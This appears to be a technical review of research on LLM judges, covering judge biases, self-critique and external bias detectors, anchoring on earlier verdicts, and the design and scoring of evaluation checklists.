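In one failure, the question was "What link was confirmed by Wakefield's paper on autism in the Lancet?" The correct answer hesitantly said there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The wrong one said Wakefield had documented a link in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. Claude first chose the wrong answer. In its critique, it recognised that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but it found no bias and kept its verdict, reasoning that the wrong answer responded more directly to the question.

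The critique prompt has the judge assess whether it was biased, which is a question about motive. The judge can identify a claim as false and still give an innocent reason for having chosen it. The prompt also requires "clear, specific evidence" of bias and tells the judge to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. These rules probably help explain why the critique pass never changed a correct verdict on this set to a wrong one, but they also make wrong verdicts harder to overturn. The specific instruction avoids the question of motive by telling the judge to discount citations before it decides.

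A critique prompt could instead have the judge check whether the chosen answer's main claim is true. That would suit factual questions like this one, but the judge would then be attempting the task a second time rather than checking for bias.

#### How much comes from extra reasoning

Some of the gains may already come from such a second attempt. The standard prompt forbids an explanation, while the critique calls for step-by-step reasoning. In the verbosity set, the right answer is just a number and the wrong one is a long calculation, so a judge that works through the calculation may find the mistake whether or not it thinks about bias. Yin and colleagues don't report a fair control, in which the judge would be asked to reason about correctness, with no mention of bias, and then decide again.

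They do report results for critiques that don't specify which bias to look for. In a generic version, Claude considered whether "any systematic bias" had affected the verdict. In another, it received descriptions of all seven biases without being told which applied. The table shows how many percentage points each version gained or lost against the standard prompt.

| Bias | Bias named | All seven described | Generic critique |
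|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | +5.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 |
| Position | +5.2 | +2.8 | +5.8 |
| Verbosity | +4.6 | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| Sentiment | +3.4 | +3.4 | +3.8 |
| Bandwagon | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Formatting | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Yin and colleagues describe the general critique as nearly as effective as one that names the bias. That holds for position and sentiment bias, but not for verbosity, where the general critique gained 0.8 points compared with 4.6, or for authority, where it gained 2.0 compared with 5.6. Averaged over all seven biases, the gain was 3.1 points with the bias named, 2.1 with all seven described and 1.8 with the general critique. The general critique also involved reasoning, so extra reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect on Claude. A developer who doesn't know which bias to expect would do better to describe the likely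 ones than to ask about bias in general.

#### Showing the judge its earlier verdict

Yin and colleagues tested whether a judge would defend its own verdict when reviewing it. They told Claude in one version that the verdict was its own and in another that it came from a different model. The results differed by at most 0.8 points on any bias, so the stated source made little difference.

Both versions still showed Claude the earlier verdict, which can influence a judge no matter who gave it. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, after people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving the attempt number and a random earlier score below 4. The note lowered average scores for seven of the eight models, by 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, though the shift was tiny for some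 of the others.

The same thing happened with categories. In a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content, GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. In a second group, the researchers attached a wrong label to each of 219 messages. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them when shown it. The note showing the label also included other details, so the experiment doesn't isolate the label's effect.

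A warning to disregard the earlier result helped here. Only 7 of 163 correct classifications changed to the wrong label, and accuracy was the same with and without the note. But the warning didn't help in a test on one scored text, where GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.46 with it and 0.43 without it. Step-by-step reasoning increased the fall to 0.63.

These experiments had no critique step, so they don't show how strongly anchoring affects a self-critique pass. Anchoring may be one reason 78 of Claude's 106 authority errors survived. A developer could test this by leaving the first verdict out of the third prompt and comparing the results.

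### An external critic

Researchers trained separate models to critique judges' verdicts before judges could do it this well themselves. The best-documented is the Reasoning-based Bias Detector from Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. It reads the judge's verdict and analyzes whether it is biased, ending with "Yes" or "No". If the answer is "Yes", the judge receives the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector answers "No" or the process reaches a limit.

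To train it, Yang and colleagues made a neutral and a biased version of each test item. If a judge was right on the neutral version and wrong on the biased one, they labelled the second verdict biased. A larger reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the researchers kept about 1,670 analyses that reached the correct label. They used these to fine-tune four small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias together.

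A detector trained only on the labels learned to reject longer answers. It did well on the original test set, where shorter answers were right, but its accuracy fell to zero on a new set where longer answers were always right. The detector trained on full analyses didn't have this problem.

The judge gained more from the detector's full analysis than from its verdict alone. On the verbosity pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was .716 without the detector, .764 when it received only the detector's "Yes" or "No", and .912 when it received the full text. That text can include the solution to the problem. In a published example about when a man's son was born, the detector works out the correct number of years before it comments on bias.

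#### Its case against prompting

Yang and colleagues argue that instructions are "insufficient to alter the model's underlying behavior", especially in weaker models. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt with a warning and their 8-billion-parameter detector, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Bias | Plain prompt | With a warning | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | .562 | .576 | .940 |
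| Position (consistency) | .534 | .558 | .614 |
| Bandwagon | .656 | .664 | .710 |
| Sentiment | .861 | .856 | .900 |

The warning was mild, so the result is weak evidence against prompting as a whole. For verbosity bias, it asked the judge to be objective and added that length should not affect the verdict because longer answers aren't necessarily better. It didn't define the bias or include a safeguard for short answers, and the judge couldn't explain its choice.

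The 2026 results only partly contradict it. Yin and colleagues tested newer judges on the same verbosity pairs with a much fuller instruction, which still made no clear difference. The two papers disagree on whether a judge can supply its own critique. On those pairs, the trained external detector had almost no advantage left over self-critique. Self-critique brought Claude to .986, gpt-oss-120b to .958 and Gemma to .916, while the detector brought them to .978, .972 and .894.

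Better judges are the most likely reason. When Yang and colleagues asked the untrained version of their 8-billion-parameter model to detect bias, it was right 51.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was right 76.2% of the time without training, and the trained 8-billion-parameter detector was right 81.8% of the time. Self-critique may therefore not work as well for a small or old judge as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

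#### Biases outside its training

The detector was less dependable on the three biases it hadn't been trained on. With the 2026 judges, it improved all three results on authority bias. On confidence bias, it lowered the results for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma and left Claude's unchanged. On formatting bias, it lowered all three. The five drops ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points, and only Claude's on formatting, from .976 to .950, was larger than two standard errors. Self-critique improved all nine results.

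The detector did more harm on position bias, which its training had covered. Consistency fell from .837 to .604 for Gemma, from .874 to .820 for Claude and from .800 to .762 for gpt-oss-120b. In the 2025 tests, the detector had raised consistency for all eight judges. A detector that sees one order at a time can't observe whether the verdict would change if the answers were swapped, so its analysis may push the judge in different directions in the two orders.

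Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a detector retrained on the new biases would probably do better. They also used only the 8-billion-parameter version. On LLMBar pairs chosen to test verbosity bias, that version raised the average accuracy of eight older judges from .681 to .691, while the 14-billion-parameter version raised it to .792.

Running the detector takes about 1.5 seconds per item on a high-end GPU, and Yang and colleagues estimate the added cost at $0.0024 with GPT-4o as the judge. The larger burden is hosting a second model and collecting new training data for each additional bias. Larger judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also often kept verdicts that the detector had flagged.

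### Choosing by bias and budget

The table suggests where to start. Each suggestion needs testing on the developer's own judge, particularly where the evidence comes from older models.

| Problem | First addition to try | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or irrelevant citations | A specific instruction, then a self-critique pass if many errors remain | 1, then 3 |
| Long wrong answers | A self-critique pass that names verbosity bias | 3 |
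| Padding in equally good answers | None of these additions reliably helped | – |
| Markdown in equally good answers | Step-by-step reasoning, with an instruction about formatting | 1 |
| A note about majority opinion | Delete the note, or use a self-critique pass if that is impossible | 1 or 3 |
| Order, when ties are acceptable | An order swap with step-by-step reasoning | 2 |
| Order, when every pair needs a winner | An order swap, with a person deciding the disagreements | 2 |

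When only one call is possible, having the judge reason before its verdict is the safest addition, and it is easy to combine with an instruction. The combination should still be tested, because reasoning made some judges favor longer answers more strongly. Yin and colleagues leave open whether an instruction and a self-critique pass work better together than separately.

Whether making three calls per pair instead of one is worthwhile depends mostly on how many errors the judge makes to begin with. A self-critique pass on 500 pairs takes 1,000 extra calls. For Gemma on verbosity bias, it corrected a net 76 verdicts, or one for every 13 extra calls. For Claude on confidence bias, it corrected two, or one for every 500 extra calls.

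A developer could save money by running an order swap first and using the critique only where the two verdicts disagree. That would concentrate the extra calls on close pairs, but it would miss cases where the judge picks the answer with the invented citation in both orders. To avoid those errors, the developer would have to critique every pair or add an instruction that prevents them in the first call.

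## Writing and scoring a checklist

Whoever writes a checklist has to decide in advance what makes an answer good, whereas a debiasing instruction or a self-critique pass leaves most of that decision to the judge.

### One list per task or one per dataset

A developer can write a new checklist for each task or use one for a whole dataset. For the question "Is rice safe to eat if I left it out overnight?", a checklist written for the task can include the item "Does the response say no?", which tells the judge what to look for. A checklist shared by hundreds of food questions can only include a general item such as "Is the safety advice correct?", so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of food safety.

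Generic lists did worse when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a judge's scores to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They think their fixed list, which had items such as "response is concise", missed what each prompt specifically required.

A shared list is easier for a person to check, though, and its scores mean the same thing from one task to the next. It may also detect patterns that a list for a single task would miss. Zhou and Tan used four kinds of list to score 100 authors' replies to peer reviews at a 2019 machine learning conference. Only the two shared lists significantly predicted whether a reviewer later changed the paper's rating, but a task-specific list was best at separating accepted papers from rejected ones.

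### Five ways to generate items

Zhou and Tan sort the published methods into five types. The example items below are invented.

| Type | Scope | Starting material | Possible item for the rice question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One task | The task, sometimes with a reference answer | Does the answer say whether the rice is safe? |
| Contrastive | One task | Good and bad answers to the task | Does the answer avoid claiming that reheating makes the rice safe? |
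| Deductive | Dataset | Qualities chosen by experts, such as safety | Does the answer mention any risk to health? |
| Inductive | Dataset | Feedback, such as complaints about buried advice | Does the first sentence give the recommendation? |
| Interactive | Dataset | Remarks that people and models make while evaluating aloud | Does the answer give a time limit? |

The best-known direct method is TICK (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024). Its prompt, which Furuhashi and colleagues reproduce, tells a model to analyse the instruction and then write yes-or-no questions, usually two to eight. The questions can cover the user's stated requirements and others that are sensible for the subject. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also generates a checklist directly, but uses a much smaller model to answer the questions. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B as the judge, this cut the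 cost of large evaluations more than 50-fold.

A checklist written directly from an instruction may do little more than repeat it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a contrastive method to avoid this, in which four small models answered each instruction and a larger one listed the ways an answer could fail. On 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the contrastive list 56% of the time and the direct list 38%. They scored the contrastive lists 90 out of 100 for keeping each item to a single point, and the direct lists 68.

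GPT-4o also preferred the contrastive lists on a larger set of 500 instructions, but it rated them less comprehensive than the direct lists, while the researchers had rated them more comprehensive. Zhou and Tan tried both approaches with GPT-5 as the judge. It scored the preferred answer higher in 75 of 100 pairs with the direct lists and in 70 with the contrastive lists, a difference too small to show which approach is better.

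CheckEval, from 2024, is the standard deductive method. Lee and colleagues divided each quality into parts by hand, because models' suggestions often departed from the benchmark's definitions. Fluency, for example, became formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They wrote a seed question for each part, and GPT-4o added related ones. From a question about spelling, it produced a narrower one about proper nouns and another about incomplete sentences. A filter then removed duplicates, questions that weren't about the quality being judged, and questions where "yes" didn't mean a better text.

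Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues introduced the inductive method in 2025 for AI-written clinical notes. In the peer-review test, Zhou and Tan's version started from 1,000 sentences in which reviewers described weaknesses. It turned common complaints into questions, merged duplicates and selected a final set. Chu, Kim and Yi introduced the interactive method the same year. In their method, a program groups think-aloud remarks by theme and writes questions from each group.

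#### How complete the lists are

Checklists written by models often leave out things experts consider important. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists from GLM-4.7-Flash with expert-written ones. The model's checklists covered 52% of the experts' items according to one judge and 42% according to another. Having the model divide the subject into topics before writing the items raised these figures only to 57% and 44%.

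Furuhashi and colleagues found more overlap on a simpler benchmark, where over half of 274 items appeared in both the human-written and the generated checklists. The items that only people wrote tended to concern the output's format.

A reference answer helps a model write a better checklist. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on scores from different kinds of checklist and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The models scored 35.9% when trained with reference-based checklists, 34.8% with human-written ones, and 32.0% with ones written without references.

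Experts' first drafts also need checking. For *ProfBench* (2025), Wang, Jung and colleagues recruited specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, who spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement.

### From answers to a score

The simplest score is the pass rate, which treats all items as equally important. A weighted score gives each item i a weight wᵢ:

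weighted score = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where aᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two scores can rank answers differently. Here are two invented answers to the rice question:

- **Answer A:** "No. Throw it away, because reheating won't make it safe."
- **Answer B:** "Yes, if you reheat it until it steams. Cooked rice can carry *Bacillus cereus*, which causes vomiting, so next time put it in the fridge within an hour."

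| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer say the rice is unsafe? | 40 | Yes | No |
| Does it say that reheating won't make the rice safe? | 30 | Yes | No |
| Does it name the bacterium? | 15 | No | Yes |
| Does it explain how to store rice safely? | 10 | No | Yes |
| Does it name a symptom of food poisoning? | 5 | No | Yes |
| **Pass rate** | | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| **Weighted score** | | 70/100 = 0.70 | 30/100 = 0.30 |

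Answer B wins on pass rate even though its advice could make the reader ill. The weights correct this, and they don't have to be precise. Gunjal and colleagues use 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. If the first two items are essential, the third is important and the rest are optional, answer A still wins by 0.61 to 0.39.

ProfBench's experts weighted each criterion from 1 (additional) to 4 (critical), while Viswanathan and colleagues had the generating model assign weights from 0 to 100. RocketEval needs labelled examples because it adjusts its weights to match them, but it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about importance.

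More elaborate weighting seems to add little. Qian and colleagues combined the same item verdicts in four ways, and accuracy on pairs ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. But even their simplest method used importance weights from 1 to 5, so the result doesn't show that equal weights would work as well.

Weighting items by importance may also make scores less noisy. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 74.2% of verdicts for the least important items and about 81% for the others. Giving the least important items less weight limits how much those disagreements affect the total score.

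For some requirements, no number of minor successes should make up for a failure. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) treats these requirements as hard rules. An answer that satisfies more hard rules always ranks higher, and the other criteria only break ties. If the first two rice items were hard rules, B could not outrank A by adding more background.

#### Using the judge's probabilities

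A plain yes counts the same whether the judge was certain or nearly undecided. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that an unsure verdict about tone can therefore count as much as a near-certain one about format. One remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" as it answers:

pᵢ = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

adjusted score = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose that for answer A, the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on the second rice item and either 0 or 1 on every other item. The second rice item now contributes 18 points instead of 30, and A's score falls from 0.70 to 0.58. RocketEval uses this kind of probability-based score.

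The adjustment has little effect if the judge is nearly always confident. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that confident judgments push the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result is almost the same as a plain yes or no. Probabilities also did little to improve a weak judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where they raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3's agreement with GPT-4o on individual items only from 52.3% to 53.8%. They did remove a practical problem, since the scoring program had been unable to read 5% of the written verdicts.

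### Drafting the items

#### Specific or general wording

For the task "Compute the derivative of 2x² + 5x", one of Furuhashi and colleagues' prompts produced an item on whether the response applied the power rule correctly. Another prompt, which instructed the generator to consider possible answers, produced an item on whether the response simplified the derivative to 4x + 5. The second item is easier to judge because it contains the solution, but if the generator gets the solution wrong, every correct response fails that item.

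*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends including the necessary facts in each checklist item. "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "Mentions the capital city of Canada" because the judge doesn't have to supply the name. The paper also recommends that each item check only one thing. If an item requires a response to name George Washington as the first president and say he served two terms, a response that does only the first has no clear verdict.

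Long answers cause a similar problem even when the item makes a single point. Lee and colleagues give the example of a text that is coherent in its first half and unclear in its second, so neither "yes" nor "no" is right. Asking about each part separately would help.

Telling the generator to write items that distinguish good answers from bad ones did little in Qian and colleagues' test, raising average accuracy on 750 pairs from 48.1% to 48.4%. They then chose among alternative items by testing them on six sample answers of varying quality. This raised accuracy to 49.0%, but 17.8% of the chosen items no longer fitted the task. Screening for fit first removed those items and brought accuracy to 49.9%. The total gain is under two points, so the clearer finding is that an item can separate the sample answers well for reasons unrelated to the task.

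The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that verdicts shift with the phrasing of a checklist item. Important items therefore need testing in several wordings, as debiasing instructions do.

#### Number of items

Published checklists vary in length. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 items per task, and ProfBench's experts wrote around 15 to 60. With five equally weighted items, a score can take only six values, so ties are common. More items allow finer distinctions, but only if some answers fail them. Adding five easy items that both rice answers pass would change their pass rates from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.70 and 0.80, halving the gap without adding information. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* suggests a list on which the model fails about half the items.

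Overlapping checklist items give extra weight to whatever they measure. Three questions about sources give sources three times the influence that one question would, even if the developer didn't intend this.

#### Positive or negative phrasing

A checklist can include faults as well as merits. CheckEval keeps only questions for which "yes" means a better text, and Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults as things to avoid, such as "The response avoids misinformation". The alternative is to ask whether the fault is present and give the item a negative weight. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) does this, subtracting penalties from the total and then dividing by the maximum possible score on the positive items alone.

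Suppose the rice list gains an item about telling the reader to eat the rice, with a weight of 40.

| Answer | Negative weight: "Does it tell the reader to eat the rice?" | Positive phrasing: "Does it avoid telling the reader to eat the rice?" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70/100 = 0.70 | 110/140 = 0.79 |
| B | −10/100 = −0.10 | 30/140 = 0.21 |
| Blank answer | 0/100 = 0 | 40/140 = 0.29 |

If the judge assesses the fault the same way under both wordings, answers to the same task rank in the same order, because the positive wording only adds a constant and rescales the total. The scores themselves differ. For example, positive wording gives a blank answer points for each fault it avoids. This difference matters when a developer sets a pass mark or averages scores over tasks with different numbers of fault items.

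#### Items that don't apply

Some checklist items make sense only for certain answers. For example, it isn't obvious how a judge should score "Does each cited source support its claim?" when an answer cites no sources. Scoring it "no" penalises the answer for having no sources, which may bring back the preference for citations that the developer wanted to remove, while scoring it "yes" gives credit for a check that never took place.

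A "not applicable" option avoids both problems if the formula leaves the item out of both the number of passes and the total. An uncited answer that passes three of the four other items then scores 3/4. But answers are no longer all scored on the same items, and a vague answer that makes few claims could be exempt from most of the checklist. The developer can limit this by allowing the option only on items that depend on a feature the task doesn't require.

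A checklist should also separate "not applicable" from "can't tell". If an answer cites a source that the judge can't open, an item about that source still applies, but the judge can't tell whether the answer meets it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* scores a hard rule as zero when the evidence is insufficient.

### Who gives the final verdict

Either a formula or the judge can produce the final verdict from a checklist. Gunjal and colleagues call these explicit and implicit aggregation. In their explicit version, the judge assesses each item separately and a program calculates the weighted score. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole list with labels such as "essential" and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

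Other methods fall between the two. Furuhashi and colleagues have the judge answer every item and then choose a winner or a rating from 1 to 5. A prompt in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) ties the rating more closely to the items, with 1 meaning the response meets none of them and 5 meaning it meets all of them.

| Arrangement | What decides the result | Can an overall impression override the items? |
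|---|---|---|
| Computed score | A formula | No, though it can influence the answer to each item |
| Rating tied to the number of items met | The judge, within a stated rule | Partly, since "some" and "most" leave room for interpretation |
| Free verdict after the items | The judge | Yes |
| One rating with the list as guidance | The judge | Yes, and there are no item answers to compare it with |

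If a judge can choose the winner regardless of its checklist marks, it could mark every rice item correctly and still choose B because B sounds more knowledgeable. Authority, length or formatting can then affect the result as they would without a checklist.

Overriding the checklist can also be right. If B had told the reader to feed the rice to a baby, no item on the list would have covered it, but a judge free to reach its own verdict could still have rejected the answer. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from implicit aggregation and say that fixed weights "can be brittle". Their evidence is the performance of a model trained on the scores of an older judge, GPT-4o-mini, and doesn't show how often the judge's rating contradicted the items.

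A developer can measure how often a judge's verdict disagrees with its checklist answers. The judge answers the items and then gives a verdict, while a program calculates the weighted score from the same answers and flags the cases where the two differ. Reading a sample of those cases would show whether the judge was noticing qualities missing from the list or responding to length and polish.

Computing the score doesn't completely remove the influence of overall impressions, because a judge that likes an answer may be more generous on each item. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in 12 judges that scored essays on several traits, using a scale rather than yes-or-no verdicts. The trait scores had an average correlation of .26 beyond what real differences in quality would explain. On the two essay sets where the study compared judges and people directly, no judge showed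 more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters.

### Items that target a bias

A general checklist item can reintroduce a bias. For example, a judge biased toward citations will probably answer yes to "Is the answer well supported?" whenever the answer includes a reference. The items in the last column below are more specific. They are suggestions and, like any other prompt change, need testing on bias-injected pairs.

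| Bias | General item | Targeted item |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is the answer well supported? | Does each cited source support the claim it accompanies? |
| Verbosity | Is the answer thorough? | Does every paragraph add something the question calls for? |
| Style | Is the answer well presented? | Does the answer use the format the user asked for, if any? |
| Confidence | Does the answer sound reliable? | Does the answer state its uncertainty where the facts are disputed? |

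The authority item works only if the judge can read the sources. Without them, it would have to guess whether "Sokolov et al." wrote anything about phone batteries. The developer can supply the source text or give the judge a search tool. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes its source requirements in the conditions for passing an item, which gives the judge a stated standard.

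An answer that cites Wakefield's paper for a link between the MMR vaccine and autism could still pass the authority item, because the paper did suggest such a link. The checklist also needs an item about the claim itself, such as "Does the answer say that the vaccine does not cause autism?", with a larger weight than the authority item.

Training with checklists led Viswanathan and colleagues' models to write overviews of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a shared item to every list, with the maximum weight of 100. It covered both whether the response addressed the request without "excessive or off-topic information" and whether the tone suited the context, so a "no" doesn't show which criterion the response failed. Two separate items would make the result easier to interpret.

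When a program can check a requirement, the developer doesn't need the judge to score it. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote small programs for requirements such as including a particular keyword and averaged the results with the judge's scores. If the user asked for fewer than 100 words, a program can score that item from the word count alone, so the judge's preference for longer answers doesn't affect it.

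## Whether checklists bring judges closer to human ratings

### Early gains and their baselines

Three studies from 2024 argued for using checklists, but only some of their results compare the same judge with and without one.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, wrote 2,250 yes-or-no questions for 500 instructions. For an instruction to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, one question was whether each review was one sentence long. On 50 of the instructions, three language-processing experts assessed answers from five models, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of scores to determine which of two models had done better on each instruction. Agreement between the experts was 0.284 with the scale and 0.532 with the questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

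That result concerns people, not LLM judges. The experts also always used the scale before the questions, so some of the gain may come from seeing the answers again. GPT-4 answered the same questions and matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. GPT-4 cost $19 and the experts cost $1,416. Qin and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the questions, so the 89% doesn't show that the checklist made it more accurate.

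In CheckEval, Lee and colleagues ran 12 judges with checklists and with two methods that use a rating scale: G-Eval, which asks for a score, and SEEval, which asks for a short explanation first. On news summaries, CheckEval's correlation with human ratings was higher than G-Eval's for all 12 judges, by 0.08 on average. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from the three judges that had done worst with G-Eval: Mistral-Small (0.18 to 0.45), Llama 3.1 8B (0.24 to 0.41) and GPT-4o (0.32 to 0.50). GPT-4 Turbo only rose from 0.51 to 0.52.

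Some models did worse with the checklist than with other methods. On chatbot replies, Mistral-Small fell from 0.58 with G-Eval to 0.47 with the checklist, and Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.62 to 0.59. On the summaries, Gemma 2 9B did better with SEEval (0.49) than with the checklist (0.43). Where the checklist did help, part of the improvement may come from fewer ties, because a checklist score can take more values than a rating from 1 to 5.

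Lee and colleagues put more weight on agreement between judges, which the checklists raised by 0.45 on average. This makes scores depend less on the choice of judge, but judges can agree with one another and still differ from people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a classifier called Jev with human ratings on seven datasets that mostly use scales. The judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven. On one set of assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. On two other datasets with yes-or-no criteria, the three LLM judges matched the human verdict 70% to 80% of the time.

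Cook and colleagues reported later in 2024 that the checklists TICK generates also improved judges' correlation with human judgments. Furuhashi and colleagues point out that none of this work investigated when a judge needs a checklist.

### Using a checklist only where verdicts disagree

Furuhashi and colleagues tested eight judges on two datasets. For pairwise comparison they used 885 pairs from LLMBar, where human annotators agree more than 90% of the time. For direct scoring they used 250 InFoBench answers (five for each of 50 tasks) that three experts had rated from 1 to 5.

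GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. The basic prompt asked for precise yes-or-no items clearly relevant to the task. A "specific" version also told GPT-4o to consider possible answers. The basic checklists averaged about five items, and two other versions had half or one and a half times as many. For a "revised" version, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its own list. The last version used TICK's prompt without the worked examples.

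Without a checklist, the judge explained its reasoning and then gave a verdict. With one, it marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" before giving its own verdict. Each judge evaluated every case ten times. Pairs were shown five times in each order, and the majority verdict decided the result, with an even split counted as half right. For direct scoring, the researchers averaged the ten ratings and rounded the result.

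They also tried applying the checklist only where the ten plain verdicts disagreed. In pairwise comparison, they measured disagreement by counting the votes for the less popular answer. A 7–3 split gives a count of three, which would trigger the checklist at a threshold of three but not four. In direct scoring, they used the standard deviation of the ten ratings.

The table shows how many of the six kinds of checklist produced a significant difference when the judge used them selectively in pairwise comparison. It also shows the best and worst settings for each task, where "none" means no checklist.

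| Judge | Significant (of 6) | Pairwise: best | Pairwise: worst | Direct scoring: best | Direct scoring: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | Specific | Revised | Specific | Basic |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | Revised | None | Half length | Specific |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | Revised | Half length | Revised | TICK |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | Half and 1.5× length | None | 1.5× length | Basic |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | Specific | None | 1.5× length | 1.5× length |
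| Mistral-Small 24B | 0 | TICK | None | Revised | 1.5× length |
| Ministral 8B | 0 | TICK | None | Revised | Basic |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | TICK | None | Specific | Basic |

Twenty of the 48 pairwise combinations were significant, far more than the two or three expected by chance. But they were concentrated in four judges, and the 48 tests are not independent because they share the same pairs. Using no checklist was the worst pairwise setting for six judges, but four of those six had no significant gain from selective checklist use, so the choice of setting may have made very little difference for them.

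Direct scoring produced no significant differences. For every judge, at least one checklist setting did better than no checklist and another did worse. For Gemma 2 27B, the longer list was both the best and the worst, presumably at different thresholds. This dataset is smaller and its human ratings are noisier, with correlations between experts of only 0.353 on the easy tasks and 0.519 on the hard ones, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

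No kind of checklist performed best throughout, so a developer would have to test several on each judge and task. Selective use also takes a lot of computation, because the judge has to evaluate a case ten times before the developer knows whether the case needs a checklist, and then up to ten more times with one.

The selection rule can also miss strong biases, because it applies the checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagree. If a judge picks the more polished wrong answer ten times out of ten, the rule never applies the checklist.

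### Items that lowered agreement

To find out which checklist items helped, Furuhashi and colleagues first picked out the checklists that had moved the smallest Qwen judge's scores well away from the human label. They then removed the items one at a time and reran the judge. Suppose people rate an answer 4, and the judge averages 3.8 without a checklist and 2.2 with one. The error has grown from 0.2 to 1.8, so the checklist counts as unhelpful. If removing one item raises the average to 2.5, the error shrinks to 1.5, and that item counts as having lowered agreement.

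In the unhelpful checklists, 42.0% of 9,157 items on LLMBar and 40.7% of 1,472 on InFoBench lowered agreement in this way. These shares overstate the harm because the judge's average varies from run to run. Even if an item had no real influence, removing it would reduce the error about half the time that the score changed. On LLMBar, nearly half of the harmful items had an effect of no more than 0.1, which is one changed vote if each average covers ten votes, as in the main experiment.

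The researchers then read the 204 items with the largest harmful effects. They judged 177 (87%) usable as criteria for the task, and 77% of those matched criteria that people had written. Only 21 items clearly covered too little of the answer.

When a sensible checklist item lowers the judge's agreement with human ratings, Furuhashi and colleagues tend to suspect that the ratings are inconsistent. The low agreement between InFoBench's experts supports this explanation. It fits LLMBar much less well, because annotators there agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, yet about the same share of items lowered the judge's agreement with human ratings.

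The other possible explanation is that the checklist items are worse than they look. One InFoBench task was to identify the programming language of a line of code. Human raters and Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist both gave the answer 5 out of 5, but Qwen gave it a lower score when using a checklist. One item on that checklist was whether the response identified "printf" as characteristic of C. A correct answer that only named the language would fail this item, even though the item seems relevant.

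Wang and colleagues provide evidence that people can agree on whether an answer meets a criterion even if that criterion shouldn't be on the checklist. When additional specialists re-marked 1,127 pairs of answers and criteria from ProfBench, agreement was 0.912, close to perfect. Yet reviewers had sent many of the benchmark's criteria back for improvement during drafting.

A small judge may also have answered good items wrongly, which would lower agreement even if the list and the human ratings were both sound. The ablation can't separate these causes, but a developer could by having people answer the items themselves. If their yes-or-no answers predict their overall ratings well, the judge is the problem. If not, either the list omits something people care about or the ratings are unreliable. Having the same people rate the same responses again would help show which.

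### What a checklist adds to a current judge

Newer judges agree well with human preferences when they use checklists, but this doesn't show that the checklists improve agreement. Zhou and Tan tested AutoChecklist on 100 RewardBench pairs with known human preferences. Using TICK-style checklists written by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 scored the preferred answer higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10, with 15 ties.

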